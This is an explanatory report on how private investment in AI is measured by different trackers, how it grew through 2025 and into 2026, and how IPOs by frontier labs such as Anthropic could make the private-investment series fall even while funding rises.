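# Private investment in AI and whether its growth will flatten

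## What private investment in AI is and how it is counted

Private investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is money that outside investors pay for ownership stakes in privately held AI companies, meaning those whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were both privately held throughout 2025, as were thousands of smaller firms. Such companies sell new shares in funding rounds, mostly to venture capital funds, technology companies and state investment funds. The largest rounds go to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, and the labs pay much of the money to data center owners.

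The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put private investment in AI at $344.7 billion for 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure. Other organizations' totals for 2025 range from $211 billion to about $270 billion. A forecast of whether the growth will continue has to specify which of these figures it is about, because a switch between sources can be mistaken for a boom or a slump.

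### The path of one dollar

A pension fund that wants to invest in young companies seldom picks them itself. It commits money to a venture capital fund, whose managers buy stakes in start-ups. PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private markets, lists these commitments in a separate table from start-up deals. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q4 2025* (2026), which PitchBook publishes with the American venture capital trade association, counts a fund's full size in the year the fund closes to new investors, regardless of when its managers spend the money. The totals for commitments and deals can differ widely. In 2025, US venture funds raised $66.1 billion, while US start-ups of every kind took in $339.4 billion.

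Money becomes private investment when a venture fund gives it to a frontier lab in exchange for newly issued shares. A technology company can also buy the shares directly with its own cash, and PitchBook includes that money in the same total. For the lab, the money is capital rather than revenue, which comes only from customers.

The lab then spends the dollar, some of it on salaries and much of it on compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run models. Stanford HAI describes the labs' reported compute spending as largely rent for cloud capacity rather than the cost of data centers they own. So the dollar passes to a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, which books it as revenue and uses it to buy chips. The chip maker books revenue in turn. For the cloud company, the purchase is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings,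 servers and chips. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected life as a yearly charge called depreciation, so the dollar leaves the cloud company's bank account at once but lowers its profit gradually.

Electricity, by contrast, is a running cost for the cloud company and revenue for the power supplier. It leads to capital expenditure only if the supplier builds a new plant or line to meet the demand.

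| Step | In the payer's accounts | In the receiver's accounts | Private investment in AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund promises money to a venture fund | Commitment | Money available to invest | No |
| Venture fund or technology company buys new shares in a lab | Investment | Capital | Yes |
| Lab rents compute from a cloud company | Running cost | Revenue | No |
| Cloud company buys chips | Capital expenditure | Revenue | No |
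| Cloud company buys electricity | Running cost | Revenue | No |
| Power supplier builds a plant | Capital expenditure | Revenue of the builder | No |

In practice, money seldom moves in this order. Cloud companies usually build first, with borrowed money or profits from other businesses, and recover the cost from several years of rent. For some of the chips they bought in 2025, that rent will come from money a lab has yet to raise. Other chips will serve advertising or online shopping and never depend on a lab.

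### What Stanford's AI Index counts

Stanford HAI takes its investment data from Quid, a data analysis company, and publishes two totals that readers often confuse, corporate investment and private investment. Corporate investment is the larger total. It consists of private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, and public offerings, in which a company sells shares on a stock exchange. Private investment covers financing such as venture capital and private equity deals.

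Under the definitions in Stanford HAI's appendix, a company making a private placement issues new securities and keeps the proceeds. In a merger or acquisition, a buyer takes more than half of the existing ownership, and in a minority investment, less than half. The money paid for existing shares goes to their previous holders, so an acquisition can add billions to corporate investment without giving the acquired company any money to spend on chips. When a lab lists on the stock exchange, the money it raises in the offering still counts as corporate investment but no longer as private investment.

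What Stanford HAI reports as private investment may include some loans, which the term doesn't usually suggest. Quid's definition of a private placement, given in the appendix, covers debt as well as equity, and a lender gets interest but no ownership.

Quid identifies AI companies by searching business descriptions and websites in a database of more than eight million company profiles for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". The deal data come from Capital IQ, a financial database, and Quid fills gaps with Crunchbase records. Crunchbase also publishes its own total, so agreement between that total and Stanford HAI's is only partly independent confirmation. Quid counts all the money a matching company raises, whether the company trains models or sells insurance using some machine learning. In 2025, the category covering AI infrastructure, models, research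 and governance received $143.2 billion, about 42 percent of the total. The rest went to areas such as data management, medicine, robotics and financial technology.

To qualify, a company must have received more than $1.5 million in total over about ten years, according to the appendix. A small deal by a qualifying company therefore still counts. Readers often mistake the threshold for a minimum deal size, and the chart subtitle in Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), a page from a research site that republishes the index, can be read that way. The threshold is also not adjusted for inflation, so it gets slightly easier to clear every year. Neither point changes the dollar total much, because a few very large deals dominate it.

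Deals with undisclosed amounts are another gap in the count. Stanford HAI lists 5,505 private investment events for 2025, of which 324 have no known size. The average it reports, $66.5 million, is the $344.7 billion total divided by the other 5,181 events, so the undisclosed deals must count as zero in that total.

By design, the private series excludes listed companies' research budgets and data centers, as well as most government programs. The excluded public money is modest in the United States, where Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion of federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. It is large in China, where state-backed "guidance funds" put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. By comparison, Chinese private investment in AI was $12.4 billion in 2025.

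### How the other trackers count

PitchBook's rules are stricter about debt. It counts equity investments from any outside source, from individual investors to corporations, and deals that mix equity with debt, but it puts debt-only financings in a separate dataset. PitchBook's report with the trade association covers companies headquartered in the United States, and its worldwide AI totals appear elsewhere.

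*Venture Pulse Q4 2025* (2026), a quarterly survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, takes its deal data from PitchBook. Its headline figure of $512 billion for 2025 covers venture capital in all industries and usually excludes rounds in which a private equity firm is the only investor. KPMG also reports $286.9 billion of corporate venture investment for the year. This figure is easy to misread because it includes the full value of every round in which a corporation took part. If a chip maker puts $100 million into a $10 billion round, the whole $10 billion counts.

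Crunchbase works from reported deals, and records of the youngest companies arrive late, according to its method note, which CryptoRank reprinted with a Crunchbase article on early 2026. Crunchbase's total for seed funding, the first money a start-up raises, grows noticeably after a quarter has ended. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses a fourth database, Preqin. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* identifies AI firms by Preqin's industry labels and an automated keyword search. The OECD also expects later additions to its data, mainly of small deals.

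The definition of an AI company affects the totals more than any of these rules. The consulting firm Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI's share of the world's venture funding in 2025 at "more than a quarter", while PitchBook and the OECD put it at more than half. Estimates of total venture funding are close, at about $141 billion from Bain and $138.1 billion from KPMG for the last quarter of 2025, so the sources must be defining AI differently. Estimates differ even more for the narrower category of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Stanford HAI reports $170.9 billion for such companies in 2025, while the OECD reports $35.3 billion, which is less than OpenAI raised in one round that year.

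Totals also change after publication. KPMG cut its figure for the last quarter of 2025 by 7 percent within three months, to $128.6 billion in *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026). PitchBook has published at least three AI totals for 2025. GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments* reported from PitchBook's first look that AI made up 52.7 percent of $512 billion, or about $270 billion. PitchBook's *Access AI/ML Investment Landscape* gives $243.9 billion, and Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals* cites a PitchBook figure of $254.4 billion. The lowest and highest totals differ by about 11 percent. If flattening means a yearly change of no more than 10 percent in either direction, a forecaster could find either flattening or growth in PitchBook's data, depending on which version they used.

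### The totals for 2025 side by side

Crunchbase and HumanX, a conference company, published a total of $211 billion for 2025, according to Çelebi's *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (2026). CB Insights, another seller of start-up data, counted $225.8 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Sector Remains Steady with Consistent VC Inflows, Shifting Deal Dynamics* (2026).

| Measure, worldwide, 2025 | Billions of dollars | Publisher |
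|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment in AI | 581.7 | Stanford HAI |
| Private investment in AI | 344.7 | Stanford HAI |
| Venture capital for AI firms (Preqin data) | 258.7 | OECD |
| Venture capital for AI firms | 243.9 to about 270 | PitchBook, GamesBeat |
| Funding of private AI firms (CB Insights data) | 225.8 | Crowdfund Insider |
| Funding of AI companies (Crunchbase data) | 211 | Çelebi |
| Venture capital, all industries | 512 | KPMG |

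Stanford HAI's two totals differ by $237.0 billion. Mergers and acquisitions account for $214.4 billion of that difference, or 90 percent, and minority stakes and public offerings account for the remaining $22.6 billion.

The gap between Stanford HAI's private investment figure and PitchBook's venture capital figure is harder to explain, because neither publisher reconciles its number with the other's. PitchBook and the trade association put AI at 65.4 percent of US deal value, or about $222 billion, while Stanford HAI reports $285.9 billion for the US. That $64 billion difference makes up most of the worldwide gap, which is about $75 billion using PitchBook's first-look figure. Stanford HAI's US figure would equal 84 percent of the venture capital PitchBook recorded in the country across all industries. So Quid must include many companies that PitchBook does not label as AI, or count money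 that PitchBook does not label as venture capital, such as pure loans and private equity deals. It probably does both. The published methods allow for both explanations but do not show how much each contributes.

The choice of data series affects the trend in AI investment as well as the total. In the OECD's data, AI venture capital in 2025 barely exceeded its 2021 peak of $257.3 billion, while in Stanford HAI's data, private investment in AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2025.

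Some reports have mixed up Stanford HAI's two totals. *Graphs That Explain the State of AI in 2026*, an automatically updated web page, gave private investment as $581 billion and assigned $344 billion of it to the United States. Both figures are wrong, since $344.7 billion is private investment for the whole world. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's guide to the index, notes that the index's statistics often lose their context and explains which total is which. Confusing them can badly distort a forecast. If private investment came to $600 billion in 2026, it would have grown 74 percent from the correct base, but using $581.7 billion as the base would put growth at 3 percent and make the boom seem to have ended.

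### Announcements, double counting and inflation

Many of the largest numbers in AI news belong to none of these series because they are plans or promises to spend money in the future. Stanford HAI's own timeline of 2025 includes several. The Stargate project, a data center venture of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX, plans to spend "between $100 billion and $500 billion" by 2029. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle is a promise to buy computing capacity over five years from 2027, at an average of $60 billion a year. The contract is not private investment, and none of its value belongs to 2025. It will appear as Oracle's revenue as Oracle delivers the capacity, with Oracle's capital expenditure coming earlier.

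Funding rounds have a milder form of the same problem, since investors may agree on a sum on one date and pay it on others. Stanford HAI's timeline dates OpenAI's $40 billion round to March 31, 2025, while KPMG's text places it in the third quarter. This difference doesn't affect the annual total, but a round that spanned two calendar years could shift tens of billions of dollars from one year to the next.

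Payment in kind is harder to see from outside. A cloud company may pay for part of its stake in a lab with credits that the lab can use on the company's servers. If a tracker records the headline value of the round, it counts these credits as private investment, although no cash has moved for them. The cloud company can then book revenue when the lab uses the credits. Neither Quid's method note nor PitchBook's has a rule for credits.

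Adding private investment to capital expenditure produces a larger error. Suppose a lab raises $10 billion and pays $8 billion of it to a cloud company, which spends $7 billion on chips. Adding the funding round to the chip spending gives $17 billion of AI investment, although investors supplied only $10 billion. The overlap is greater when the cloud company was also one of the lab's investors, an arrangement called vendor financing. Subtracting one series from the other does not work either, because much capital expenditure is not funded by private investment. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related capital formation in the European Union, which includes companies' internal spending and public money, could have reached €294 billion in 2023. That is about 2.4 times the OECD's figure for global AI venture capital that year. To avoid double counting, a total can combine sources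 of money (new shares, loans, retained profits) or uses of money (chips, buildings, salaries, power), but not both.

Overlooking inflation is the easiest of these errors to make, because two charts can have the same label and original data but use different dollars. Stanford HAI reports current dollars, the amounts people actually paid. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026) converts the generative AI part of Quid's data into constant 2021 dollars. US consumer prices rose by roughly 19 percent between 2021 and 2025, so Stanford HAI's $170.9 billion becomes about $144 billion in 2021 dollars. A reader who took the 2025 value from the Our World in Data chart and the 2026 value from a news report in current dollars would find growth of nearly a fifth even if funding had not changed.

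Our World in Data explains that it adjusted the figures with the US consumer price index because no price index exists for the particular things AI companies buy. The consumer index shows what else the same money could have bought, so the adjusted series is a fair measure of how much investors gave up to fund AI. It is a poor guide to how many chips they paid for, because some AI technology has become much cheaper.

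## How fast investment has grown since 2013

By Stanford HAI's count, private investment in AI grew more than thirteenfold from 2017 to 2025, from $25.7 billion to $344.7 billion. Investment fell in both 2022 and 2023, and in 2024 it was only 4 percent higher than in 2021.

Stanford HAI's series starts in 2013, but its chart gives no exact amounts for private investment before 2017. For 2013 through 2016, the table below shows only corporate investment, which is a broader total. All amounts are in current dollars.

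| Year | Private investment ($ billions) | Change | Corporate investment ($ billions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | – | 14.6 | – |
| 2014 | – | – | 19.0 | +31% |
| 2015 | – | – | 25.4 | +34% |
| 2016 | – | – | 33.8 | +33% |
| 2017 | 25.7 | – | 53.7 | +59% |
| 2018 | 43.1 | +68% | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 58.2 | +35% | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 73.8 | +27% | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 145.4 | +97% | 360.7 | +63% |
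| 2022 | 113.0 | −22% | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 104.3 | −8% | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 151.5 | +45% | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 344.7 | +127.5% | 581.7 | +130% |

Growth in the two columns can differ widely. In 2020 corporate investment more than doubled, while private investment rose 27 percent. The corporate column includes acquisitions, which pay a company's previous owners, so the private column is a better guide to how much new money AI companies received.

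### The peak of 2021 and the fall after it

AI investment contracted in 2022 and flattened in 2023, if a contraction is a fall of more than 10 percent and flattening is any change within 10 percent. Stanford HAI does not explain why. The most likely cause is outside AI, because the whole venture market shrank at the same time. According to KPMG (2026), venture investment in all industries reached a record $750.9 billion in 2021. The 2025 total was still about a third lower. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) reports venture investment of $152 billion in the last quarter of 2025, the highest quarterly total since early 2022.

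Two changes for investors fit the timing of the slump, though the data are not enough to separate their effects. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5 percent in 2023, so safe bonds paid a decent return and investors had less reason to wait years for a start-up to turn a profit. Investors also found it harder to get their money back through exits, meaning the sale or stock market listing of companies they own shares in. They put some of the proceeds from exits into new start-ups. The American venture capital trade association put US exits at $217 billion in 2025 (NVCA 2026). That was twice the 2024 figure but only 27 percent of the 2021 peak, which implies a peak of about $800 billion.

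AI investment then recovered without the rest of the market. It still fell in 2023, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so excitement about the technology took more than a year to outweigh the slump. NVCA put US venture investment at $320 billion in 2025, up 51 percent, and AI's share at 65.4 percent, up from 50.9 percent. By these figures, US AI companies raised about $108 billion in 2024 and $209 billion in 2025, a rise of 94 percent. Funding for all other start-ups rose only 6 percent, from about $104 billion to $111 billion.

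Generative AI accounted for most of the worldwide rise in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that investment in generative AI companies more than tripled that year, to $170.9 billion, so it made up at least $114 billion of the $193 billion increase in private AI investment.

The 2025 increase in investment extended beyond giant rounds. The number of deals of known size rose 56 percent, from 3,329 to 5,181, and the average deal grew 46 percent. Together, these changes account for the full 2.28-fold increase. Deals under $50 million rose by about half, and the number of newly funded AI companies rose 71 percent.

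AI investment could flatten again if the whole venture market falls, as it did in 2022, or if investors lose interest in AI in particular. Stanford HAI's series contains no fall specific to AI.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The doubling time for a yearly growth rate *g* is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of 1 + *g*. At 127.5 percent growth a year, investment doubles in 0.693 / 0.822, or 0.84 years, which is about ten months. Over several years, the average yearly growth factor is the ratio of the last value to the first, raised to the power of one over the number of years. From 2017 to 2025, this is (344.7 / 25.7) to the power of 1/8, or 1.38, so investment grew by an average of 38 percent a year and doubled about every 26 months.

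The choice of starting year makes a large difference:

| Period | Average growth per year | Doubling time | Private investment in 2027 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | 127.5% | 10 months | about $1,780 billion |
| 2023 to 2025 | 82% | 14 months | about $1,140 billion |
| 2017 to 2025 | 38% | 26 months | about $660 billion |
| 2021 to 2025 | 24% | 39 months | about $530 billion |

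All four rows use the same data, yet the highest projection for 2027 is more than three times the lowest. Growth looks fast when measured from the low point of 2023 and slow from the 2021 peak. Starting in 2017 avoids both problems, but the result still depends heavily on the final year. A forecaster using the same method a year earlier would have found average growth of 29 percent.

Percentages also make recoveries look stronger than they are. Private investment fell 28 percent from 2021 to 2023, so it had to rise 39 percent just to regain its 2021 level. Growth of 45 percent in 2024 therefore left it only about 4 percent above that level. US prices rose by much more than 4 percent between 2021 and 2024, so in real terms investment in 2024 was still below its 2021 peak.

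### Quarterly totals for 2026

Stanford HAI will not publish its figure for 2026 until 2027. Until then, the evidence comes from quarterly counts of venture capital, most of which cover all industries. In every count, the first quarter of 2026 was the largest on record, and the next two were smaller.

Start-ups worldwide raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Crunchbase data in Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). Crunchbase had counted $440 billion for all of 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1'26* (2026) reported $286 billion and KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) reported $330.9 billion.

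News reports give three different totals for third-quarter venture funding: $159 billion from Crunchbase (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026), $170.9 billion from KPMG (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026), and $187.2 billion from CB Insights (the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд*, 2026).

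| Venture capital, all industries ($ billions) | Crunchbase | CB Insights | KPMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 305 | 286 | 330.9 |
| Second quarter | 205 | about 220 | 227.4 |
| Third quarter | 159 | 187.2 | 170.9 |
| Nine months | 679 | 698.3 | about 731 |
| Third quarter compared with a year earlier | +64% | +53% | +42% |

The quarterly figures do not add up exactly to the nine-month totals because the trackers keep adding late reports. Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives Crunchbase's total as $679 billion, which is $10 billion more than the sum of Crunchbase's quarters as first published. The KPMG total is the sum of its half-year and third-quarter figures. Dominguez's newsletter *Global venture funding hits $750B* (2026) gives a higher nine-month total of $750 billion, $519 billion of which went to AI companies.

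The year-on-year comparisons in the last row use third-quarter 2025 totals of $97 billion from Crunchbase (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and $120.7 billion from KPMG (2025), both published soon after the quarter ended. CB Insights calculated its own growth rate. Investment in the third quarter of 2026 was lower than in the second quarter but much higher than a year earlier.

AI's share of venture capital rose and then slipped. Crunchbase put it at just under half in the second quarter of 2025, more than 70 percent a year later, and 64 percent, or $102 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. CB Insights counted $495.5 billion for AI companies in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.8 times as much as a year earlier and 71 percent of all venture capital. In its data, AI's share fell from about 77 percent in the first half to 55 percent in the third quarter.

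The pattern was similar in the United States. PitchBook put AI's share there at 86 percent for the first half (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and 82.7 percent for the first nine months (Dominguez, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, 2026). AI's share in the third quarter alone must have been close to 69 percent.

The number of deals fell while the amount invested rose. CB Insights counted nearly 23,500 deals in all industries over the nine months, 18.1 percent fewer than a year earlier, and about 8,200 AI deals, 21.4 percent fewer. The average deal of known size was $49.8 million, compared with $23 million in 2025, but the median rose only from $3 million to $3.4 million, so the typical start-up benefited little from the boom. In Stanford HAI's data for 2025, AI deals grew both larger and more numerous. Either the pattern changed in 2026 or the two databases cover small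 deals differently.

Some of the apparent fall in deals comes from late reporting. KPMG first counted 7,579 deals for the third quarter of 2025 and then 9,434 in its next edition, according to InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*. The deal count rose 24 percent but the dollar total rose only 4 percent, to $125.6 billion, so dollar totals for a recent quarter are much more reliable than deal counts. KPMG reported a drop from 10,277 deals in the first quarter of 2026 to 8,467 in the second, the lowest number since 2017. A revision of the same size would erase that drop.

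No tracker has yet published a worldwide total for October or November. AlleyWatch's *The October 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) counted $20.8 billion in venture funding for US start-ups in October, about two-thirds of it for AI companies. The total was 25 percent lower than in September and 71 percent higher than in October 2025. September's total was 54 percent higher than August's, according to AlleyWatch's September report (2026).

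City totals fluctuate even more. AlleyWatch (2026) counted a record $4.94 billion for New York in October, 73 percent of it from three rounds, and $1.02 billion in its November report (2026). These monthly figures are too noisy to show a change in the trend, but they suggest that 2026 has passed the 2021 record for all venture capital, since KPMG's nine-month total was only $20 billion short of it.

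If AI investment in the fourth quarter matches the third, CB Insights' AI total for 2026 will be about $599 billion. Stanford HAI's figure for 2025 was $119 billion higher than CB Insights', and the same gap in 2026 would put Stanford HAI's figure at about $718 billion, slightly more than double its 2025 figure. This estimate is rough, and the gap may well change, but CB Insights' total for the first nine months of 2026 is already 44 percent above Stanford HAI's figure for all of 2025.

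### The largest rounds

Much of the unevenness within 2026 comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which raised far larger rounds than anyone else. The table lists some of the largest AI rounds of 2025 and 2026, with exact dates where sources give them. For the first two entries, Stanford HAI cites the companies' own announcements.

| Company | Date | Amount ($ billions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 31, 2025 | 40 | Stanford HAI |
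| Anthropic | September 2, 2025 | 13 | Stanford HAI |
| xAI | Third quarter of 2025 | 5.3 | SiliconANGLE |
| Anthropic | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 15 | KPMG |
| Prometheus | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 6.2 | KPMG |
| xAI | First quarter of 2026 | 20 | KPMG |
| Anthropic | First quarter of 2026 | 30 | KPMG |
| OpenAI | Late March 2026 | 122 | Huxiu |
| Anthropic | May 28, 2026 | 65 | Huxiu |
| Prometheus | Second quarter of 2026 | 12 | KPMG |
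| DeepSeek | Second quarter of 2026 | 7.4 | KPMG |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | 10 | Kommersant |
| Databricks | Third quarter of 2026 | 5 | International Business Times |
| Safe Superintelligence | Third quarter of 2026 | 5 | International Business Times |

Prometheus is an American AI start-up backed by Jeff Bezos, DeepSeek is a Chinese frontier lab, Databricks sells data management software, and Safe Superintelligence is a research lab. Elon Musk's xAI has since merged with his rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026.

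The trackers agree closely on the largest amounts. Crunchbase's first-half total for OpenAI and Anthropic, $217 billion, equals the sum of the three rounds in the table. CB Insights' nine-month totals, $132 billion for OpenAI and $95 billion for Anthropic, also match. The only clear discrepancy is OpenAI's $10 billion in the third quarter. Crunchbase appears to omit it from that quarter's list, which starts with the $5 billion rounds of Databricks and Safe Superintelligence, and may have counted it as part of the March round.

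The labs' funding rounds have grown faster than the market. OpenAI's March 2026 round was three times the size of the one it announced a year earlier. Anthropic's rounds went from $13 billion to $65 billion in less than nine months, doubling about every four months. Four more doublings would take a single round past $1 trillion, so growth at that pace cannot last long.

### Growth without OpenAI and Anthropic

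Without the three largest rounds in the table (OpenAI's $40 billion and Anthropic's $15 billion and $13 billion), Stanford HAI's 2025 total would be $276.7 billion, still 83 percent more than the full 2024 total. This understates growth in the rest of the market, because the 2024 total still includes that year's largest rounds.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for much more of the investment in 2026. CB Insights counted $495.5 billion of AI investment in the first nine months of the year, compared with about $177 billion in the same period of 2025. The two labs raised $227 billion of the 2026 amount and at least $53 billion of the 2025 amount.

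| AI funding in the first nine months ($ billions) | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI companies | about 177 | 495.5 | about 180% |
| Without OpenAI and Anthropic | about 124 | 268.5 | about 117% |

The labs therefore supplied about 55 percent of the increase. Without them, AI investment still more than doubled, and in nine months it exceeded CB Insights' total of $225.8 billion for all AI companies in the whole of 2025. If one lab had delayed a round, the growth rate for 2026 could have changed by tens of percentage points, but investment could not have been flat that year.

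### Reading a weak quarter after a giant round

Crunchbase's total for investment in all industries fell 48 percent between the first and third quarters of 2026, from $305 billion to $159 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic account for the entire fall. They raised $152 billion in the first quarter and $65 billion in the second, and Crunchbase appears to include no investment in them in the third. Without them, the quarterly totals are $153 billion, $140 billion and $159 billion.

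CB Insights' AI figures show the same pattern. Funding for AI companies fell from an average of $196 billion a quarter in the first half to $103 billion in the third quarter, but without the two labs it rose from about $88 billion a quarter to $93 billion. According to International Business Times, a record 27 companies across all industries raised $1 billion or more in the third quarter, compared with 16 in the second and 14 in the first.

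These figures don't show rapid growth within 2026 either. Without the two labs, KPMG's quarterly total fell slightly, from about $179 billion in the first quarter to $162 billion in the second and between $161 billion and $171 billion in the third. Most of the increase came earlier. Crunchbase's total rose from $84 billion in the third quarter of 2025, excluding Anthropic's round, to $153 billion in the first quarter of 2026, excluding both labs. It then stayed near that level, although late reports will probably raise the figure for the third quarter of 2026 a little.

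Converting a quarterly change into an annual rate makes the distortion worse. KPMG's total rose from $128.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $330.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Repeating that growth rate for four quarters would multiply investment by 44, while repeating the 25 percent drop in the third quarter of 2026 would cut it by more than two-thirds. Neither result is a sensible forecast. A sum over the latest four quarters is steadier because it always covers a full year. In KPMG's data, that sum rose from about $815 billion in the year to June 2026 to $860 billion in the year to September, even though the third quarter was the weakest of 2026 so far.

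However, a four-quarter sum only delays the drop that follows a giant round. KPMG's sum will fall when the first quarter of 2027 replaces the first quarter of 2026, unless investors again put in more than $330 billion in three months.

The same applies to calendar years. If CB Insights' AI total for 2026 comes to $599 billion, a full year at the third quarter's pace would bring in $413 billion in 2027, a drop of 31 percent, even though every quarter of 2027 would be more than 80 percent above the 2025 average. The date of a single deal could also change the result. By November 2026, International Business Times had reported that OpenAI was close to another round of about $30 billion, which will count toward 2026 if it closes in December and toward 2027 if it closes in January.

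## How to word the question, and how forecasters' answers have fared

Whether such a year would count as the end of the boom depends on how the forecaster worded the question. People who ask if the curve will flatten may mean slowing, which is growth at a lower rate than before, or they may mean flattening or contraction as used above, where a fall of 10 percent separates the two. The 10 percent limit is a convention, and with a limit of 5 percent, the 8 percent fall of 2023 would count as a contraction.

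### One series, several answers

Suppose that investment in some technology ran as follows:

| Year | Investment ($ billions) | Change in dollars | Change in percent | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 200 | +100 | +100% | Growth |
| 3 | 300 | +100 | +50% | Slowing |
| 4 | 320 | +20 | +7% | Flattening |
| 5 | 280 | −40 | −12.5% | Contraction |

In year 2, a forecaster predicts that the curve will flatten the next year. The forecast is right if flattening means that percentage growth slows, but wrong if it means that investment changes by at most 10 percent. A reader might see no flattening of either kind on an ordinary chart, because investment rises by $100 billion in both years and the line stays straight. The slowdown appears as a bend only on a logarithmic chart, where equal percentage changes have equal heights. The answer also depends on which years are compared.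 Investment contracts between years 4 and 5, but in year 5 it is only 7 percent lower than in year 3, so someone who compares those two years finds flattening under the 10 percent definition.

Slower growth is the least useful outcome to forecast because it is so likely. Private investment in AI grew 127.5 percent in 2025, and any lower rate in 2026 counts as slowing. If the rough estimate of $718 billion for 2026 is correct, growth slowed even though investment more than doubled.

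The answer also depends on what the forecaster counts. If companies spent all the money in the table on chips and no chip wore out, the value of the installed chips would rise 30 percent in year 5, from $920 billion to $1,200 billion, even though spending fell that year. Compute would grow even faster if chips got cheaper. After a 30 percent fall in the price of computing power, the same money would buy 43 percent more of it.

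A forecaster who wants to know what AI systems will be able to do should ask about compute, and one who wants to know whether investors are losing confidence should ask about private investment. A forecaster interested in construction or suppliers' revenue should ask about capital expenditure, which can keep growing without new private investment because the large cloud companies pay for much of it from their profits.

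### When a lab leaves the private series

Private investment is a flawed measure of confidence in AI because a lab that lists on a stock exchange is no longer counted, however much money it raises there.

The proceeds of an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on an exchange, count as corporate investment but not as private investment. After the IPO, the company can fund itself by selling more shares on the exchange, issuing bonds or spending its revenue, none of which counts as private investment either. The private investment series can therefore fall in a year when the labs raise and spend more than ever.

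Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, all of which counts toward that year's private total. On November 19 it listed on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion in the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The IPO money can buy the same chips, but it doesn't count toward the private total.

The previous record was five months old. *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported on the June listing of SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI. According to *AI独角兽上市潮如何改变AI产业* (滕 and 何, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, SpaceX announced in the week of its listing that it would buy Cursor, an AI coding company, for $60 billion in shares, and it issued $25 billion of debt in the same month. Neither is private investment, because the purchase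 is an acquisition and the debt is a listed company's borrowing.

The table shows where some of the main companies stood in early December 2026.

| Company | Business | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Chinese AI lab | Listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Chinese AI lab | Listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
| Cerebras | American AI chip maker | Listed in May 2026 |
| SpaceX | Rockets, and AI through xAI | Listed in June 2026, raising $75 billion |
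| Anthropic | American AI lab | Listed in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion |
| OpenAI | American AI lab | Has filed to list; no date |
| Databricks | Data management software | Chose not to list in 2026 |

OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the company's safety and alignment work (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). A forecast for 2027 has to allow for the possibility that OpenAI is ready but doesn't list that year.

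Databricks had a different reason to wait. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, called 2026 a terrible year to go public because SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were together expected to raise more than $200 billion from the stock market (Dina, 2026, *Databricks CEO*). Companies that wait for this reason stay in the private investment data longer, and Databricks went on to raise $5 billion privately in the third quarter.

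More Chinese labs may also leave the series by going public. 滕 and 何 note that in June 2026 Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, began letting AI model companies list under a rule originally meant for drug developers that are not yet profitable.

The listings that have already happened are enough to distort the private total for 2027. Of the roughly $599 billion projected from CB Insights' data for 2026, Anthropic accounts for $95 billion and xAI for about $20 billion. If every other AI company raised the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, the absence of these two would still cut the total by $115 billion, or 19 percent, which would count as a contraction even though no investor had lost interest in AI. If OpenAI, which raised $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026, also listed before taking any more private money, the fall would be 41 percent.

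Listings also add to private investment, because investors put some of the proceeds into new start-ups. But that takes time, and it would probably not fill a gap of this size within a year.

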